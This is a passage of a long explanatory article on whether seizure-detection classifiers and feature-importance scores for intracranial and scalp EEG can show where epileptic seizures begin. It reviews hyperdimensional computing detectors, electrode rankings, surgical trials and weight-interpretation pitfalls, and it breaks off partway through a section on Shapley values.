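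So a good part of the final performance comes from the voting, regardless of what the code contains. Pale and colleagues also used equal amounts of seizure and non-seizure data, which makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. The Bern group later restored amplitude information by adding mean amplitude and line length to its 2021 detector.

### What the code keeps and what it loses

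Each step is easy to understand, which is why the *Primer* calls the method transparent. But a clinician could understand every step and still not know why an alarm went off, because the detector outputs only two distances, say 0.41 to the ictal prototype and 0.44 to the interictal one.

A learned seizure code can be traced back to electrodes by undoing the binding. Applying XOR with electrode 1's string to $S$ gives a noisy version of the symbol at electrode 1, and the closest of the 64 stored strings identifies that symbol. Looking at individual bits doesn't help because, as Stock, Taelman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hyperdimensional Computing*, every element of a hypervector carries a little of all the information, so no single element can be linked to a specific property.

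This works well for a single sample. With 64 electrodes, the recovered string matches the right symbol at about 55% of positions and the wrong ones at about 50%. With 10,000 bits, random scatter is only about half a percentage point, much smaller than that gap.

Tracing a code back to electrodes gets harder once the program has bundled many samples. According to the appendix to the 2020 paper, if one symbol makes up more than half of a window, the bundle is an exact copy of that symbol and all information about the others is lost. In its example, a window contains the symbols A, A, A, B and C. A has three of the five votes at every position, so the bundle is identical to A.

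With A, A, B, B and C, no symbol has a majority, but the bundle still loses the counts. A and B outvote C where their bits agree and cancel out where they differ, leaving C to decide. The bundle therefore matches each symbol at 75% of positions, so it can't be used to tell that C occurred only once.

Symbol counts can be recovered more accurately from larger windows. In the appendix, Burrello and colleagues simulated windows of 512 symbols, with counts either spread evenly or concentrated on some symbols. With 64 possible symbols and strings of more than 2,000 bits, the counts recovered from the bundle correlated with the true ones at above 0.9. This simulation bundled one stream of symbols without binding them to electrodes. *One-shot Learning for iEEG Seizure Detection Using End-to-end Binary Operations* (Burrello, Schindler and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, reports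 the same correlation and describes comparing $H$ directly with the 64 symbol strings. In the full detector, that comparison would not recover the counts without first unbinding one electrode, because a bound string doesn't resemble its symbol.

Even then, the signal from one electrode is faint. By a rough calculation for 64 electrodes and evenly spread symbols, each symbol at one electrode shifts the agreement with $H$ by about half a percentage point, which is no more than the random scatter. A symbol that dominated the electrode's window would still stand out. So one could probably tell from the code that electrode 25 showed a slow rhythm, but not recover its full symbol counts.

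The loss also occurs when a clinician would most want detail, because one symbol tends to dominate during seizures. For the smooth 4 Hz wave described above, 000000 makes up more than half of the symbols once the voltage falls for about 55% of each cycle.

One of Burrello and colleagues' comparison methods is easier to trace. It counts the 64 symbols at each electrode and gives the counts to a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum, so each electrode's share of the total can be calculated exactly without decoding. Its accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 94.37%, compared with 95.42% for hypervectors. It recognised seizures 1.5 seconds sooner but raised more false alarms in some patients.

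The clearer advantage of hypervectors is memory. The two prototypes take up 2,500 bytes for any number of electrodes, while the linear classifier needs 256 bytes per electrode, or about 16,000 bytes for 64 electrodes. The difference matters in an implanted device with a small battery, but much less on a hospital computer used to plan surgery.

### Locating the seizures

To find where seizures begin, Burrello and colleagues did not decode the detector's prototypes. They went back to the symbols and built two new prototypes for every electrode. One bundles the symbol strings from the first ten seconds of a seizure, and the other those from ten seconds between seizures. The electrode's score is the distance between them:

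$$\text{score}_j = \Delta(P_j^{\text{interictal}}, P_j^{\text{ictal}})$$

A score near 0 means the electrode produced much the same mix of symbols in both periods, and a score near 0.5 means the two mixes have almost nothing in common. The team assumes that electrodes with higher scores are closer to the seizure onset zone.

The scores are a sensible measurement, but they don't faithfully explain the detector's output, because the program doesn't use that output to compute them. If an artefact on electrode 12 triggered an alarm, the scores could still be highest at electrode 40.

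Hypervectors aren't necessary for the score either. The score measures how much the mix of ups and downs changed at one electrode, and a program could compare the symbol counts directly. That would also avoid the majority problem, which applies in full here because each prototype contains only one electrode. If a symbol takes up 51% of the ten seconds at one electrode and 95% at another, both ictal prototypes are exact copies of that symbol's hypervector. The scores can then differ only because of what the two electrodes recorded between seizures.

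The ten-second window also captures more than the start of a seizure. Patient 1's seizures lasted 14 seconds on average and patient 6's lasted 15, so for them the window covers most of the seizure, including any spread. An electrode can score highly because slow, lopsided waves developed there after the seizure spread from elsewhere.

### Which hemisphere?

For 11 of the 16 patients, surgeons had implanted roughly equal numbers of electrodes on both sides of the brain. The program compared the left and right scores using a t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. If that probability was below 0.01, the program named the side with the higher average. Its answer matched the experts' conclusions from the 2015 study by Rummel and colleagues for all 11 patients. Random guessing would achieve that about once in 2,048 tries, so the scores clearly contain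 some information about the side.

How impressive this result is depends on how hard the task was. The first ten seconds of a seizure often look very different on the two sides of the head, so a simple measure such as line length might have worked as well. The team compared its detector with several other methods but did not do the same for localisation.

The p-values are much less informative than they look. When a result was not significant, the program added more seizure or interictal windows and repeated the test until p fell below 0.01. Stopping at the first significant result produces more false positives than the 1% the threshold implies. The rule also cannot conclude that a patient's seizures start on both sides, although Burrello, Schindler and colleagues (2018) describe this happening in a few patients.

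The final analysis needed only one seizure and five interictal windows for every patient except patient 9, who needed two seizures, so the team did not have to repeat the test many times. They chose the interictal windows at random and note that the choice might influence the results.

A bigger problem is that the t-test treats every score as independent. For patient 2, the team reports p = 6.7 × 10⁻²⁷ from 256 scores (64 electrodes over four seizures). But neighbouring electrodes on a strip record similar activity, and the same electrode tends to behave similarly from one seizure to the next. If scores on strips of eight electrodes had a correlation of 0.5, the 64 electrodes would provide about as much information as 14 independent ones, and recording four seizures would provide less than four times that information. The difference in this patient is large (an average of 0.26 on the left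 and 0.10 on the right), so the conclusion probably holds, but the p-value is a poor guide to how confident a surgeon should be.

The same score can mean different things in different patients. In the tests with the fewest seizures, patient 5's healthy side averaged 0.194, higher than the seizure side in seven of the other ten patients. A clinician therefore could not tell from a score of 0.19 alone whether to worry.

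### Which lobe?

Burrello and colleagues then tried to identify the lobe. They did not know which lobe each electrode covered, so they grouped the electrodes by strip, splitting the longer strips in two, and tested whether one group's scores stood out. The paper does not explain how they then matched the strip that stood out to a lobe. For the reference, one epileptologist identified each patient's lobe by eye. The table combines the results with clinical details from elsewhere in the paper.

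| Patient | Side and type of epilepsy in the clinical details | Lobe chosen by the expert | Lobe chosen by the program | Engel class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right, temporal | Right temporal | Right temporal | 2 |
| 2 | Left, temporal | Left temporal | Left temporal | 1 |
| 5 | Left, temporal | Left temporal | Left temporal | 2 |
| 6 | Right, **frontal** | Right temporal | Right temporal | 4 |
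| 8 | Left, temporal | Left temporal | None | 4 |
| 9 | Right, **frontal** | Right temporal | Right temporal | 2 |
| 11 | Left, temporal | Left temporal | Left temporal | 4 |
| 12 | Right, temporal | Right temporal | Right temporal | 2 |
| 13 | Right, temporal | Right temporal | Right temporal | 1 |
| 15 | Left, temporal | Left temporal | Left temporal | 1 |
| 16 | **Right**, temporal | Left temporal | Left temporal | 1 |

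The program agreed with the expert in 10 of 11 patients, but the expert chose a temporal lobe for all 11. A rule that always chose the temporal lobe on the side with the higher scores would have done at least as well. The program didn't have that rule built in, so its agreement is still some evidence in its favour, but these patients can't show whether it would recognise a seizure that starts in another lobe.

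Three rows also contradict the clinical details. Patients 6 and 9 have frontal lobe epilepsy according to one table and a temporal seizure origin according to another. Patient 16's seizures come from the right hemisphere in the clinical details and in the hemisphere test, where the right side scored far higher, but the lobe results list them as left temporal. These may be copying errors, or the expert may have seen seizures begin in the temporal lobe of patients whose overall diagnosis was frontal lobe epilepsy. If the clinical details are right and the lobe table is wrong for all three, the program found the correct lobe in 7 of 11 patients. The patient 16 entry is the most worrying for anyone planning an operation, because confusing left and right is more likely to be a spreadsheet error than a clinical one.

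The expert was Kaspar Schindler, one of the paper's four authors, who also marked when each seizure began. The program's ten-second windows start at the moments he marked, and the team checked the program's answer against his reading of the same recordings. The results therefore show that the scores agree with one experienced reader, but not that either found the epileptogenic zone. In the study by Chinedu-Eneh and colleagues, specialists often disagreed about the outline of the onset zone.

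Surgical outcome could provide a more independent check, and the team compares its results with the Engel classes. They report that the program agreed with the expert for every patient in classes 1 and 2, and could not single out a lobe for one patient in class 4. This is weak evidence that the program can recognise cases in which surgery is likely to fail, because three of the 11 patients were in class 4 and the program confidently named a lobe for the other two. If the one missing answer had fallen on a patient at random, the chance of that patient being in class 4 would have been 3 in 11, or 27%.

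Patients 6 and 11 are more informative than patient 8. In both cases, the program and the expert agreed on the lobe, but surgery brought no worthwhile improvement. The operations may have failed for reasons unrelated to the location, or the program and the expert may both have identified a place that the seizures reached early but did not depend on.

Even identifying the lobe perfectly would be of limited use to a surgeon, who needs to know which part of it to remove. The 2020 paper shows scores for individual electrodes in one patient, with the onset zone marked, but does not measure their accuracy electrode by electrode. The group's 2021 detector ranks individual electrodes, which is a more demanding test.

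### Later hyperdimensional detectors

Some later designs make the detector's own output easier to trace. Pale, Teijeiro and Atienza (2022), in *Hyperdimensional computing encoding for feature selection*, give each feature its own stretch of the hypervector instead of mixing all the features together. A program can then compare just that stretch with the two prototypes and see which label the feature favours, and by how much. The decision is the sign of a sum over features:

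$$\text{vote} = \operatorname{sign}\left[\sum_{i} (\text{dist}_{\text{non-seizure},i} - \text{dist}_{\text{seizure},i})\right]$$

A positive total means "seizure". Each feature adds its own term, so the breakdown is the same calculation that produced the label, which makes it faithful. Pale and colleagues use the breakdown to choose features and explicitly leave the interpretation of individual decisions for other work.

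Using the same layout with one stretch of the code per electrode would show how much each electrode contributed to an alarm, which the 2020 localisation scores do not. However, the code would have to be longer or its parts would be noisier. If 64 electrodes shared 10,000 bits, each would get about 156, and random scatter in its distances would rise from half a percentage point to about four. An electrode's contribution to an alarm also wouldn't necessarily show where the seizure began.

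One prototype per class may not be enough. Pale, Teijeiro and Atienza (2021) point out in *Multi-Centroid Hyperdimensional Computing Approach for Epileptic Seizure Detection* that EEG patterns vary a lot between people, brain states and moments within a seizure, so each of the two labels covers very different signals. In *Exploration of Hyperdimensional Computing Strategies for Enhanced Learning on Epileptic Seizure Detection* (Pale, Teijeiro and Atienza, 2022), standard hyperdimensional computing performed worse than the best alternatives, but a version that combined several prototypes per class with several passes over the training data matched a random forest.

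Several prototypes could help a clinician if each represented a recognisable kind of seizure, but someone would have to look at the recordings behind each one to find out. *Combining General and Personalized Models* (2023) instead compares the seizure and non-seizure prototypes of different patients to measure how similar they are. This is easy to do with prototypes if all the patients' models start from the same random strings, but it doesn't show what two patients' seizures have in common.

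Du, Ren and colleagues, in *Hyperdimensional Computing with Multi-Scale Local Binary Patterns*, adapted the symbols to scalp EEG, where noise easily disturbs the direction from one sample to the next. Their program averages neighbouring samples before comparing them, at several scales chosen to match the length of epileptic spikes. For example, averaging over eight samples makes a six-bit pattern cover 56 samples instead of seven. At equal code length, using several scales improved accuracy by 3.03% over a single scale. The averaging should also make the symbols easier to relate to the trace, since a reader can see a 50-millisecond wave but not a step between two samples. Du and colleagues report that they can identify from the hypervectors where focal seizures are and when they begin, though scalp recordings can at best locate seizures much more coarsely than a surgeon needs.

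*Epileptic Seizure Detection Using Hyperdimensional Computing and Binary Naive Bayes Classifier* (Huang, Meng and Li, 2025) prioritizes speed and accuracy. It keeps the six-bit patterns and the Bern recordings but replaces the comparison against two prototypes with a naive Bayes classifier. The classifier estimates how often the bit at each position is 1 during seizures and between them, then combines these probabilities into a label. The average delay fell from 15.9 seconds in the 2020 paper to 4.31 seconds. But a single bit position has no meaning of its own, so a clinician could not interpret a list of the most influential positions until someone translated it back into electrodes and symbols.

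Schindler and Rahimi, two of the 2020 paper's four authors, have since moved further from readable codes. *A Composable Channel-Adaptive Architecture for Seizure Classification* (Carzaniga, Hersche and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote, describes a model that uses a deep network to turn each channel's voltages into learned features, then combines the channels with a method related to binding and bundling. The whole model has between one and two million parameters. Training on other patients first lets it adapt to a new patient from a single seizure. On the long Bern recordings, its median F1 was 0.78 or 0.79, depending on the network, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for the same networks trained on nearly all of that patient's seizures.

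The only part of this model tied to a particular electrode is one learned number per channel. In effect, the model treats channels with similar numbers as related. Carzaniga and colleagues plot these relationships and find blocks of similar channels, which they presume belong to the same physical electrode, along with some links between distant channels. They did not test whether the plot shows where a seizure starts.

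## Do the electrodes a classifier singles out show where seizures begin?

When a seizure detector gives an electrode a high score, a surgeon could interpret the score in three ways. The electrode may help the detector tell seizures from rest. It may lie in the onset zone, where seizures start. Or it may lie in the epileptogenic zone, so that removing the tissue around it would stop the seizures. Detectors learn only to tell seizures from rest, so a high score is at best indirect evidence that an electrode lies in either zone.

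### Spread, conduction and gaps

Seizures often spread within seconds. Suppose a one-minute seizure starts at electrode A as a faint, fast ripple, reaches electrode B four seconds later, and causes large slow waves there until it ends. A classifier trained on the whole minute will rely more on B than on A, because B looks clearly abnormal for 56 of the 60 seconds. A surgeon who removed only the tissue around B would leave the source in place. Sometimes the gap is even shorter. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Improving EPilepsy Surgery Management and progNOsis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software (VEP)*, the registry entry for a French surgical trial, seizures often begin with discharges that very rapidly involve several distinct brain regions.

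Volume conduction is a separate problem. Brain, skull and scalp all conduct electricity, so the signal from one source can reach many scalp electrodes. A classifier can rely on any of them, and nothing ensures that it uses the one nearest the source. Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026) warn in *EEG-PRISM* that scores for single channels can mislead for this reason.

Conduction affects intracranial electrodes less, but the choice of reference can have a similar effect. In the Bern recordings, the program subtracts the median of all the clean electrodes from each channel. If a seizure reaches more than half of the electrodes at once, the median itself contains seizure activity, and subtracting it can put an inverted copy of that activity into channels that were quiet.

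A classifier's ranking always has a top electrode, even when the surgeons placed none in the onset zone. In a talk summarised in EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, the neurologist Nigel Pedersen lists limited electrode placement among the reasons epilepsy surgery fails.

### Ranking electrodes by how well they detect seizures

The 2021 detector by Burrello and colleagues shows how far apart detection and location can be. To rank a patient's electrodes, the team trained a small version of the detector on each electrode alone. For every second of recording, this version outputs a seizure probability between 0 and 1. A Fisher score then measures how well those outputs separate seizure seconds from the others. In its usual form for two classes, it is

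$$F = \frac{(\mu_{\text{ictal}} - \mu_{\text{interictal}})^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{ictal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{interictal}}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average output in each state and $\sigma^2$ its variance. If an electrode's outputs average 0.9 during seizures and 0.1 between them, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both states, it scores 32. An electrode with averages of 0.6 and 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 0.5.

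The formula treats every second of a seizure alike, so it doesn't show which electrode changed first. The group's 2020 localisation scores at least used only the first ten seconds. The ranking also compares detectors that each use one electrode, so it doesn't show how much each electrode contributed to an alarm from the full detector.

The ranking works very well for shrinking the detector. Average accuracy was 96.85% with all electrodes and 95.98% (95.31% in the paper's introduction) with only the top 10%, which is between four and ten electrodes per patient. Using fewer electrodes matters for an implant, because processing four instead of 64 takes about a sixteenth of the energy.

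The ranking is much less useful for locating where seizures begin. Burrello and colleagues report that the onset-zone electrodes were in the top 44% of the ranking, plus or minus 24 percentage points, but the wording is ambiguous. If 44% is the average position of an onset electrode, the ranking is barely better than a random one, which would give 50%. If it is how far down the list one must go to include every onset electrode, the result is considerably better than chance. With four onset electrodes, for example, a random ranking would reach the last of them at about 80%. On either reading, the top 44% of 64 electrodes is 28 electrodes, far too many to guide a surgeon.

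When Burrello and colleagues cut the list to less than 10%, three of the 16 patients had no onset-zone electrode left. Sensitivity then fell by about 8% and specificity by about 3%, which they attribute to the missing onset electrodes. Missing the zone in three of 16 patients is probably better than chance, because if six of a patient's 64 electrodes lay in the onset zone, six picked at random would miss it entirely 54% of the time. So the ranking contains some information about where seizures start, but a surgeon who trusted only the top few electrodes would have missed the onset zone completely in those three patients.

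### Other ways to single out electrodes

Other teams have used different methods. Hashemi, Peng and colleagues (*AI-Driven SEEG Channel Ranking for Epileptogenic Zone Localization*, 2025) rank the recording contacts on depth electrodes, thin probes that each carry 6 to 16 contacts. They train XGBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees, and score each contact with SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output. Rostami, Einizade and Laleg-Kirati (*SpaTeoGL*, 2026) link electrodes with similar signals into networks. Mason, Neri and colleagues (*Reading Across Space, Time and Frequencies*, 2026) break each seizure into a few patterns and classify contacts by their role in each pattern. An older method by Varatharajah, Berry and colleagues (*Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Real-time Intracranial EEG Monitoring to Automate Interictal Identification*, 2018) uses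 only recordings from between seizures. The last row of the table covers scalp EEG.

| Source | Patients | Reference standard | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burrello and colleagues (2021) | 16 | Onset zone | Onset electrodes in the top 44% ± 24 |
| Hashemi and colleagues | 5, all treated with laser surgery | Contacts that clinicians had chosen | F1 of 92–98% for detecting seizures, no score for location |
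| Rostami and colleagues | 9, all with successful surgery | Clinicians' onset zone | 49% of onset electrodes found, 78% of the others correctly left out |
| Mason and colleagues | 35 | Clinicians' onset zone | Area under the curve 0.887, tested within each patient |
| Varatharajah and colleagues | 82 | Clinicians' onset zone | Area under the curve 0.73 |
| Shama and colleagues | 124, scalp EEG | Region named in clinical notes | Correct region, out of five, about 50% of the time |

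Hashemi and colleagues' F1 scores measure how well a classifier detects seizures, which does not show where the seizures begin. For each patient, they trained a classifier to separate seizures, plus the 20 seconds before them, from the rest of the recording. They started with the contacts that clinicians had identified as the onset, then added the other contacts on the same electrodes, and finally those on neighbouring electrodes. In one patient, F1 rose from 81% with the clinicians' two contacts to 92% with the widest selection. The eight contacts that SHAP then singled out included neither of the clinicians' two.

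Hashemi and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have overlooked contacts like these. They also say that seizure activity spreads to neighbouring electrodes, and spread alone would be enough to raise F1. All five patients had laser ablation, which destroys a small area of tissue with heat, but the paper does not report whose seizures stopped. Knowing this would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. For another patient, the paper gives two different lists of the contacts that clinicians chose, so the reference standard is also uncertain.

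Rostami and colleagues look much more closely at the onset, analysing about 3.6 seconds around the start of each seizure in overlapping half-second windows. In each window, their program connects electrodes whose voltages stay close to each other and identifies the electrodes with the most and strongest connections. As with coherence, some of these connections may only reflect a shared source.

The overall accuracy was 70%, but a program that never flagged any electrode would have been right about 74% of the time. That is because, judging by the figures for each patient, about a quarter of the electrodes were in the onset zone. The share of onset electrodes found ranged from 21% to 77% across patients. The reference standard is stronger than in most of these studies. Surgery succeeded in all nine patients, so the clinicians probably weren't far wrong about where the seizures began.

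Mason and colleagues have the best score, and their patterns are fairly easy to read. The program arranges a seizure as a block of numbers $\mathcal{X}$, with one entry for each channel, time window and frequency band, and approximates it as a sum of $R$ patterns:

$$\mathcal{X} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r \; \mathbf{c}_r \circ \mathbf{w}_r \circ \mathbf{q}_r$$

Here $\mathbf{c}_r$ lists how strongly each channel takes part in pattern $r$, $\mathbf{w}_r$ gives the pattern's course over time, $\mathbf{q}_r$ gives its strength in each frequency band, and $\lambda_r$ is its overall weight. The symbol ∘ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the others. A clinician could therefore see where, when and at what frequencies a pattern is strong. In the best version, the entries measure how strongly the rhythms of two channels depend on each other, so $\mathbf{c}_r$ covers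 pairs of channels, and the program adds up each channel's strongest links.

Mason and colleagues tested the classifier only within patients, so it learned from contacts that a clinician had already labelled in the same person. For a new patient, a clinician would have to mark some of the onset zone before the classifier could help with the rest. The best version was most accurate about five seconds into the seizure, when activity may already have spread. Every patient had at least one seizure that began with low-voltage fast activity, so the result may not carry over to seizures that begin differently. The area under the precision-recall curve, which penalises false alarms more heavily, was 0.655. Mason and colleagues prefer this measure when onset contacts are rare.

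Varatharajah and colleagues avoid the problem of seizure spread by using two hours of recording from a night without seizures. For each ten-minute stretch, their program counts spikes, high-frequency oscillations (brief bursts above 65 Hz), and moments when the strength of fast activity follows the rhythm of slow waves. A classifier then uses these counts. Combining the three markers worked better than using any one alone, but the combined score of 0.73 is modest. One reason may be that healthy brain tissue produces some of the same events.

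### Three algorithms, three onsets

The definition of "onset" matters as much as the choice of classifier. Gascoigne, Vila-Vidal and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Methodological Variations in Seizure Onset Localisation Algorithms using intracranial EEG*, ran three algorithms on 100 seizures from the same 16 Bern patients that Burrello and colleagues used. Imprint identifies the first channels with lasting changes in any of eight features. The Epileptogenicity Index detects an early rise in fast activity relative to slow activity. Low Entropy Map detects increases in power confined to a few contacts.

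Any two of the algorithms identified the same or similar onset channels (at least 75% overlap) in only 1.8% to 2.9% of seizures, and channels with little or no overlap (at most 25%) in 27% to 60%. Low Entropy Map found no onset in 26 seizures, the Epileptogenicity Index in 30 and Imprint in one. The median onset covered 3.4% of channels for Imprint, 5.1% for the Epileptogenicity Index and 16.1% for Low Entropy Map.

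Gascoigne and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to design choices that look minor, such as what counts as normal activity. For example, suppose power rises from 100 to 150 in a noisy channel and from 5 to 50 in a quiet one. An algorithm that compares each channel with its own past will flag the quiet channel, where power rose tenfold. If the algorithm pools the channels into one baseline, the noisy channel stands out more. Other choices were whether to count increases in slow activity and whether to count a sudden flattening of the trace, which can mark the start of a seizure.

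The team did not compare the results with clinicians' markings or with surgery, so the study can't show which algorithm is best. All three algorithms are easy to explain, but they gave three different answers for most seizures, and understanding them perfectly would not tell a surgeon which answer is right.

### From the scalp to the brain

With scalp recordings, a method must also work out which part of the brain produced the signal. Shama and colleagues do this for EEG foundation models, which are large networks trained on thousands of hours of unlabelled recordings and then adapted to a particular task. Their tool, EEG-PRISM, takes the scores that an attribution method gives each channel at each moment and distributes them among 5,524 possible sources inside the brain.

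The tool relies on a standard physical model in which the voltage at each electrode is a weighted sum of the activity at all the sources, $x_j = \sum_i W_{ji} z_i$. Each source then receives the score

$$A_i = z_i \sum_j W_{ji}\,\frac{A_j}{x_j}$$

where $A_j$ is the score of electrode $j$. In effect, each source gets credit in proportion to its share of the voltage. This step is exact, provided that the source activity $z_i$ is right.

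However, $z_i$ can't be measured from the scalp, and readings from 19 electrodes can't determine thousands of unknowns. For example, suppose two sources reach one electrode with weights of 1 and 0.5. Activities of 2 and 4 give a voltage of 4, and so do activities of 4 and 0. If the electrode's score is 1, the first solution gives each source 0.5, while the second gives all of it to the first source, even though the voltage and the classifier are the same. EEG-PRISM uses a standard solver that picks one solution by adding assumptions, and any error in that solution carries over to the map.

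In simulated recordings with a single active source, EEG-PRISM's estimate of the source's location was off by about 3 cm on average. The team then tested it on scalp recordings from 124 people with focal seizures. They trained five models, which told seizure windows from others with about 88% accuracy. From the first 30 seconds of each seizure, EEG-PRISM selected the region with the highest total score (left front, right front, left back, right back or centre). This matched the region in the clinical notes about half the time.

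The 50% result is well above the 20% that random guessing among five regions would give. But seizures began at the right back in 45 of the 124 patients, so always naming that region would be correct for 36% of them. Shama and colleagues point out that the models were never given the locations where seizures began, which makes 50% more impressive. However, they do not report how well the source estimate would have done alone. A source with strong estimated activity tends to receive a high score whatever the classifier has learned, so some of the success may come from the solver. The 30-second window also gives seizures plenty of time to spread. Shama and colleagues suggest that the tool could help with planning surgery, but an error of 3 cm under simulated conditions is large compared with the scale of many operations.

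### Surgery as a reference standard

Most of these scores measure how well the program agrees with a clinician, who usually worked from the same recordings. If a seizure started between the electrodes, both will miss it, and their agreement will count as a success. A program that located the source more accurately than the clinician would score lower for disagreeing.

Surgical outcome is a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the trace. The Virtual Epileptic Patient, a model from Marseille, has been tested against both standards. According to *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*, the model builds a network of the patient's brain from MRI scans and gives each region equations that can switch between normal and seizure activity. It then adjusts the equations until the simulated seizures resemble the recorded ones. The model handles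 seizure spread more directly than a detector does because it can represent a region that joins a seizure without starting it.

*Delineating epileptogenic networks using brain imaging data and personalized modeling* reports a retrospective test of a model on 53 patients. The model's precision was 0.6, meaning that about four in ten of the regions it flagged were not on the clinicians' list. Among the 25 patients who had surgery, an average of 2.8% of the flagged regions lay outside the tissue surgeons removed in those who became seizure-free, compared with 40.7% in those whose seizures continued. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* explains that these apparent false alarms may be epileptogenic tissue that surgeons left behind.

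This is better evidence than agreement with a clinician, but the size of the operation could also explain some of the difference. Removing more tissue makes it more likely that the area a model singles out is included, and may also make it more likely that seizures stop. A fair comparison would need to account for how much tissue each patient had removed.

*An individual data-driven virtual resection model based on epileptic network dynamics* made a similar comparison in 24 children, using magnetic fields recorded outside the head. The model selected one volume of brain to remove, and its prediction agreed with the surgical outcome in 19 children. In two of the five failures, the volume lay near the removed tissue. The paper suggests functional disconnection as a possible explanation. An operation can work by cutting a seizure's connections while leaving its source in place, in which case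 a program that correctly identified the source would appear to be wrong.

Each patient also has only one surgical outcome, which isn't enough to check the ranking of every electrode. If a surgeon removes the tissue around 20 electrodes and the seizures stop, the tissue around any one of them may have been essential. If the seizures continue, the surgeon may have removed too little, or the source may have been somewhere else. Patients who never had an operation, often because clinicians couldn't agree on where the seizures began, have no surgical outcome, although they would benefit most from a better way to locate the source.

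The true epileptogenic zone in a real brain is unknown, so some researchers use simulated patients, whose zone they can set themselves. *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort* (Dollomaja, Wang et al., 2025) describes 30 such patients, created from the data of real ones. A method that fails on these patients probably has a problem, but success shows only that it can find the kind of zone the simulator produces.

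### Trials of computed markers

A randomised trial avoids many of these difficulties because it compares patients whose surgeons used a marker with similar patients whose surgeons did not. The clearest result so far is discouraging, and comes from the Dutch trial in *Intraoperative electrocorticography using high frequency oscillations* (2022). High-frequency oscillations had looked more specific to epileptogenic tissue than spikes, the usual guide, and the trial tested whether they were at least as good in practice. Surgeons recorded from the exposed brain during the operation and used either oscillations or spikes to decide how much tissue to remove.

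A year later, 26 of the 39 patients in the oscillation group were seizure-free (67%), compared with 35 of 39 in the spike group (90%). More patients in the oscillation group had a type of lesion with a poor prognosis. Adjusting for this reduced the gap to about 8 percentage points, but the trial still could not show that oscillations were as good as spikes. It took place at a single centre, and a different way of detecting the oscillations might do better. But oscillations did not help surgeons who acted on them, even though they had matched epileptogenic tissue in earlier studies. There is less evidence for the electrode rankings than those studies provided for oscillations.

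The Virtual Epileptic Patient is now in a larger trial called EPINOV, with a planned 356 patients at 11 French centres. Surgeons see the model's results for one randomly chosen group and plan as usual for the other. The Institut de Neurosciences des Systèmes, which runs the project, will compare the groups' seizure frequency after one year and check whether the model changed the surgeons' plans. It will also run the model afterwards on control patients who had surgery and compare the results with their outcomes. The surgeons and patients know who is in which group, which could affect how they report seizures. If the model rarely changes surgeons' plans, the two groups may do about equally well however accurate it is.

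EPINOV has not yet reported its main results. At a 2025 summit, the EBRAINS research organisation presented two case studies. In one, the model suggested that a smaller operation could have stopped the seizures, but nobody can now check this simulated result in that patient. EBRAINS expected the evaluation phase to end in late 2026, with the analysis to follow. The commercial version of the software will need further clinical testing before hospitals can use it.

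## Do feature importance scores show what the classifier relied on?

In one of Hashemi and colleagues' patients, SHAP singled out eight contacts that clinicians had not chosen. The seizure may have spread to those contacts, or the clinicians may have overlooked them. SHAP can also give a high score to a contact that recorded only noise, if the classifier used that noise to clean up the signal from another contact.

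Importance scores often describe a classifier's calculation accurately, but they are much less reliable for showing where in the brain a signal comes from, which is what a surgeon needs to know.

### Weights in a linear model

Because a linear classifier outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, the simplest way to judge importance is to compare the weights. This works only if the inputs have similar scales. If an amplifier doubled the voltage from one electrode, training would halve that electrode's weight, and the classifier would behave as before. Multiplying the weight by the input's value avoids this problem, because the product is what the input adds to the output.

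Rescaling does not solve a deeper problem that Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe. In their simplest example, channel 1 records a brain signal $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the disturbance:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

If channel 1 records a signal plus noise and channel 2 records only the same noise, subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The weights are equal in size, so channel 2 looks as important as channel 1, although it contains no signal.

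The weights still accurately describe the calculation. If the electrode for channel 2 fell off, the heartbeat would contaminate the output, so a clinician who wants to know which electrodes the classifier depends on should look at the weights. But Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who took the weights to show where the signal comes from could cut in the wrong place and miss the right one.

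To find out where the signal is, they multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, which lists how strongly each pair of channels varies together. Suppose $s$ and $d$ are independent and each has a variance of 1. Channel 1 then has a variance of 2, channel 2 has a variance of 1, and the covariance between them is 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2-1 \\ 1-1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

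The result, called an activation pattern, correctly places the signal in channel 1 only. For a classifier with one output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and that output.

Weights can be even more misleading than this. In a second example, the two classes differ only in channel 1, but the best classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class labels, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone.

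Haufe and colleagues then simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels arranged in a grid. The signal made up 10% of each recording, a single disturbance 60% and other noise 30%. The correlation between a classifier's weights and the true map of the signal was 0.44 for a plain classifier, 0.65 for one that forces many weights to zero, and 0.76 for one that keeps all weights small. The patterns computed from the same classifiers reached 0.96 to 0.99. All three classifiers put large weights on a corner of the grid that had no signal, and they did so consistently across datasets, so a significance test would have found those weights significant. The short list of channels from a model with few non-zero weights can therefore be wrong, even though such a model may look easier to check.

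The covariance between each channel and the class label, which can be computed without a classifier, recovered the true map about as well as the patterns did. So a pattern mostly describes the recordings, and a clinician can learn little from it about how the classifier works.

### Shapley values

Forests and deep networks don't have one weight per input, so developers use attribution methods, which score the inputs after training. SHAP builds on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. A feature's score is the average change in the prediction when that feature joins the others:

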